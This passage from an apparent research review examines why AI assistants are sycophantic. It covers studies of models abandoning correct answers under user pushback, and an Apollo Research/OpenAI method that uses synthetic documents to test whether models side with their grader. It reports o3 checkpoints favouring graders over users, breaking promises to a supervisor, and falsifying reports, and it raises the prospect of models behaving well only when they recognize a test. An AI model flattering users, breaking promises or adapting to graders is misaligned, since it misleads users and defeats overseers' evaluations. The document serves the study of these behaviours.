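Sycophancy also doesn't look like ordinary learning from evidence. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's remark may contain real information, so a model that changes its answer may be reasoning well. If so, it should change loosely held answers more often than firm ones. Yao and colleagues found this pattern when the suggestion came with the question. When the user instead replied "I think the answer is X" after the model had answered, the released models and their intermediate versions switched on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, and for most of them, being more certain did little to reduce switching. OLMo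 2 switched on all of its firmest answers. Qwen2.5 was the exception, switching on nearly all of its loosest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

### Sycophancy that the evaluator could have caught

Partial observability explains a false booking confirmation well, because the user cannot see the error. Much sycophancy concerns things the evaluator can see or easily look up:

- **Arithmetic and established facts.** Half of the SycEval questions are grade-school math problems. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) describes a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate facts when the user pushed back.
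- **Praise.** The user reads all of it. They may be unable to judge whether a poem deserves it, but no event is hidden from them.
- **Approval of the user's conduct.** Here the user was present at the quarrel and the assistant was not. If anyone lacks information, it is the assistant, which hears only one side.

Models agree with simple false statements such as 18 − 12 = 5, a stock example of sycophancy, less often than the example's popularity suggests. When Vennemeyer and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B only about facts it could state correctly, its rate of sycophantic agreement was close to zero before they steered it. Models seem much more likely to abandon a simple fact when a user argues with them than to accept a false statement at the start.

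These cases show that sycophancy can occur without hidden information, but they don't prove that hidden information played no part in training. An evaluator with only two minutes may not check a sum they could have checked. A model may also learn to agree where nobody can verify the answer, and then do the same where anyone can. Still, better access to the facts would be an incomplete remedy. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues had all the facts about their own quarrels and still gave the affirming chatbot better ratings.

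### A habit or a view of what the grader wants

An assistant might flatter because training made flattery a habit, or because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards and predicts that flattery will score well. The two kinds of assistant behave the same way as long as the grader likes flattery. If they have evidence that the grader wants something else, only the first would keep flattering.

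Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, use this difference to measure what they call reward-seeking. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, change a model's beliefs about its grader and observe whether its behavior follows:

1. They write thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer the opposite. For example, the grader might want single quotation marks and the users double ones.
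2. They write a second set with the preferences reversed.
3. They train one copy of the model on each set and give both copies the same programming tasks.
4. If each copy adopts the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model sides with the grader.

The documents must describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what users want. If they mentioned only the grader, the model might infer that users want the same thing and adopt the style for their sake. Using documents also avoids stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which a capable model may recognize as a test.

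To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

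Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task.

| Share of promises broken | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

In both cases, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The later version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the notable change is the drop to 9%. A developer who saw only the 9% result might think the model had become honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

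Models that others had trained to cheat on programming tests also sided more with the grader. On one style choice, the average shift in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

These experiments don't measure sycophancy. The training run was for capabilities and the tests involved writing code, whereas sycophancy mostly concerns conversation. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may rely on simple rules for satisfying users in ordinary chats and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. The o3 versions also prioritized the grader over the user, so a model like them would flatter users only when it expected a reward for doing so.

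The method could still settle the question for sycophancy, but nobody appears to have used it for this. One set of documents would describe graders that reward blunt corrections and users who want agreement, while the other would describe graders that reward agreement and users who want blunt corrections. If an assistant flattered equally after either set, its flattery would be a habit.

Whether sycophancy is a habit or a strategy affects how far sycophancy tests can be trusted. An assistant that adapts its answers to its grader may correct users when it recognizes a test and flatter them otherwise. Developers have begun to look for signs of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. The formal models don't distinguish a habit from a strategy, because they specify only which answers become more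 common, and the two earn the same reward when they produce the same answers.

### The predictions side by side

The table covers only sycophancy in deployed assistants, so it may list a prediction as untested even if a simulation has confirmed it. "Contradicted" means that the evidence conflicts with the model as a general account of sycophancy, though not every model was intended as one.

| Model | Direction | Size | Form | Conditions |
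|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcomes (Lang and colleagues) | Untested: nobody has compared true and apparent returns | No prediction | Untested: deceptive inflation or overjustification | Contradicted: sycophancy also occurs where nothing is hidden |
| Limited effort (Wang and Huang) | Untested: the true weights are unknown | Untested | Contradicted for giving way to a bare objection, since keeping an answer takes no effort | Untested |
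| Preference for agreement (Shapira and colleagues) | Supported in public reward models; untested where developers keep their rewards secret | Untested: no published gaps and pressure | Supported for false agreement; untested for praise and approval of conduct | Supported: the behavior exists before preference training. Contradicted: prompts do not influence one another |
| Ratings before the outcome (*RLHS*) | Untested: supported only in the simulated shop | No prediction | Untested for flattery and agreement | Untested: nobody has asked flattered users to rate the advice again later |
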